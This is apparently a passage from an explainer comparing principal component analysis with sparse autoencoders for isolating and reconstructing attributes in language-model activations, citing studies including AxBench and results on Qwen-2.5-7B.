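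These rules help PCA in two ways. First, PCA can combine as many components as an attribute needs, so it doesn't matter much if no single component matches the attribute. Second, PCA loses nothing when it converts an activation into components and back, whereas an SAE introduces error unless its reconstruction is perfect. Huang and colleagues note that a larger error makes the SAE's results less faithful to the original model. PCA can therefore beat an SAE on this kind of test even if the SAE's individual features are easier to interpret.

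A set of principal components can isolate an attribute only if the principal axes happen to separate it from other attributes. If language and continent each have a large share in the same component, replacing that component changes both, but neither can be fully changed without replacing it. The most effective method that Huang and colleagues tested learns a rotation of the activation space, trained to change one attribute while preserving the rest. Its success is good evidence for looking beyond the neuron axes, and also suggests that a method that learns its axes has an advantage over one restricted to the principal axes.

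### Reconstruction

Reconstruction scores measure how much of an activation's squared distance from the mean a method reproduces. PCA gives the best possible score when a researcher uses the same $k$ directions for every activation. An SAE can score higher with $k$ directions per activation because it can use a different set for each one.

If three equally common features lie 120 degrees apart in a plane and exactly one is active at a time, one principal component explains 50% of the variance. An SAE explains all of it with one direction per activation, but it also has to record which direction it used.

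Delisle and Tan's figures for Qwen-2.5-7B show the same tendency in a real model. Their SAE left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained, while 64 principal components left 59% unexplained.

Even a random rotation of the axes reconstructs every activation exactly, so better reconstruction doesn't imply better features. In AxBench, the SAE scored 0.695 in one detection test and 0.917 in the other, but it used the same dictionary in both, so its reconstructions were equally accurate.
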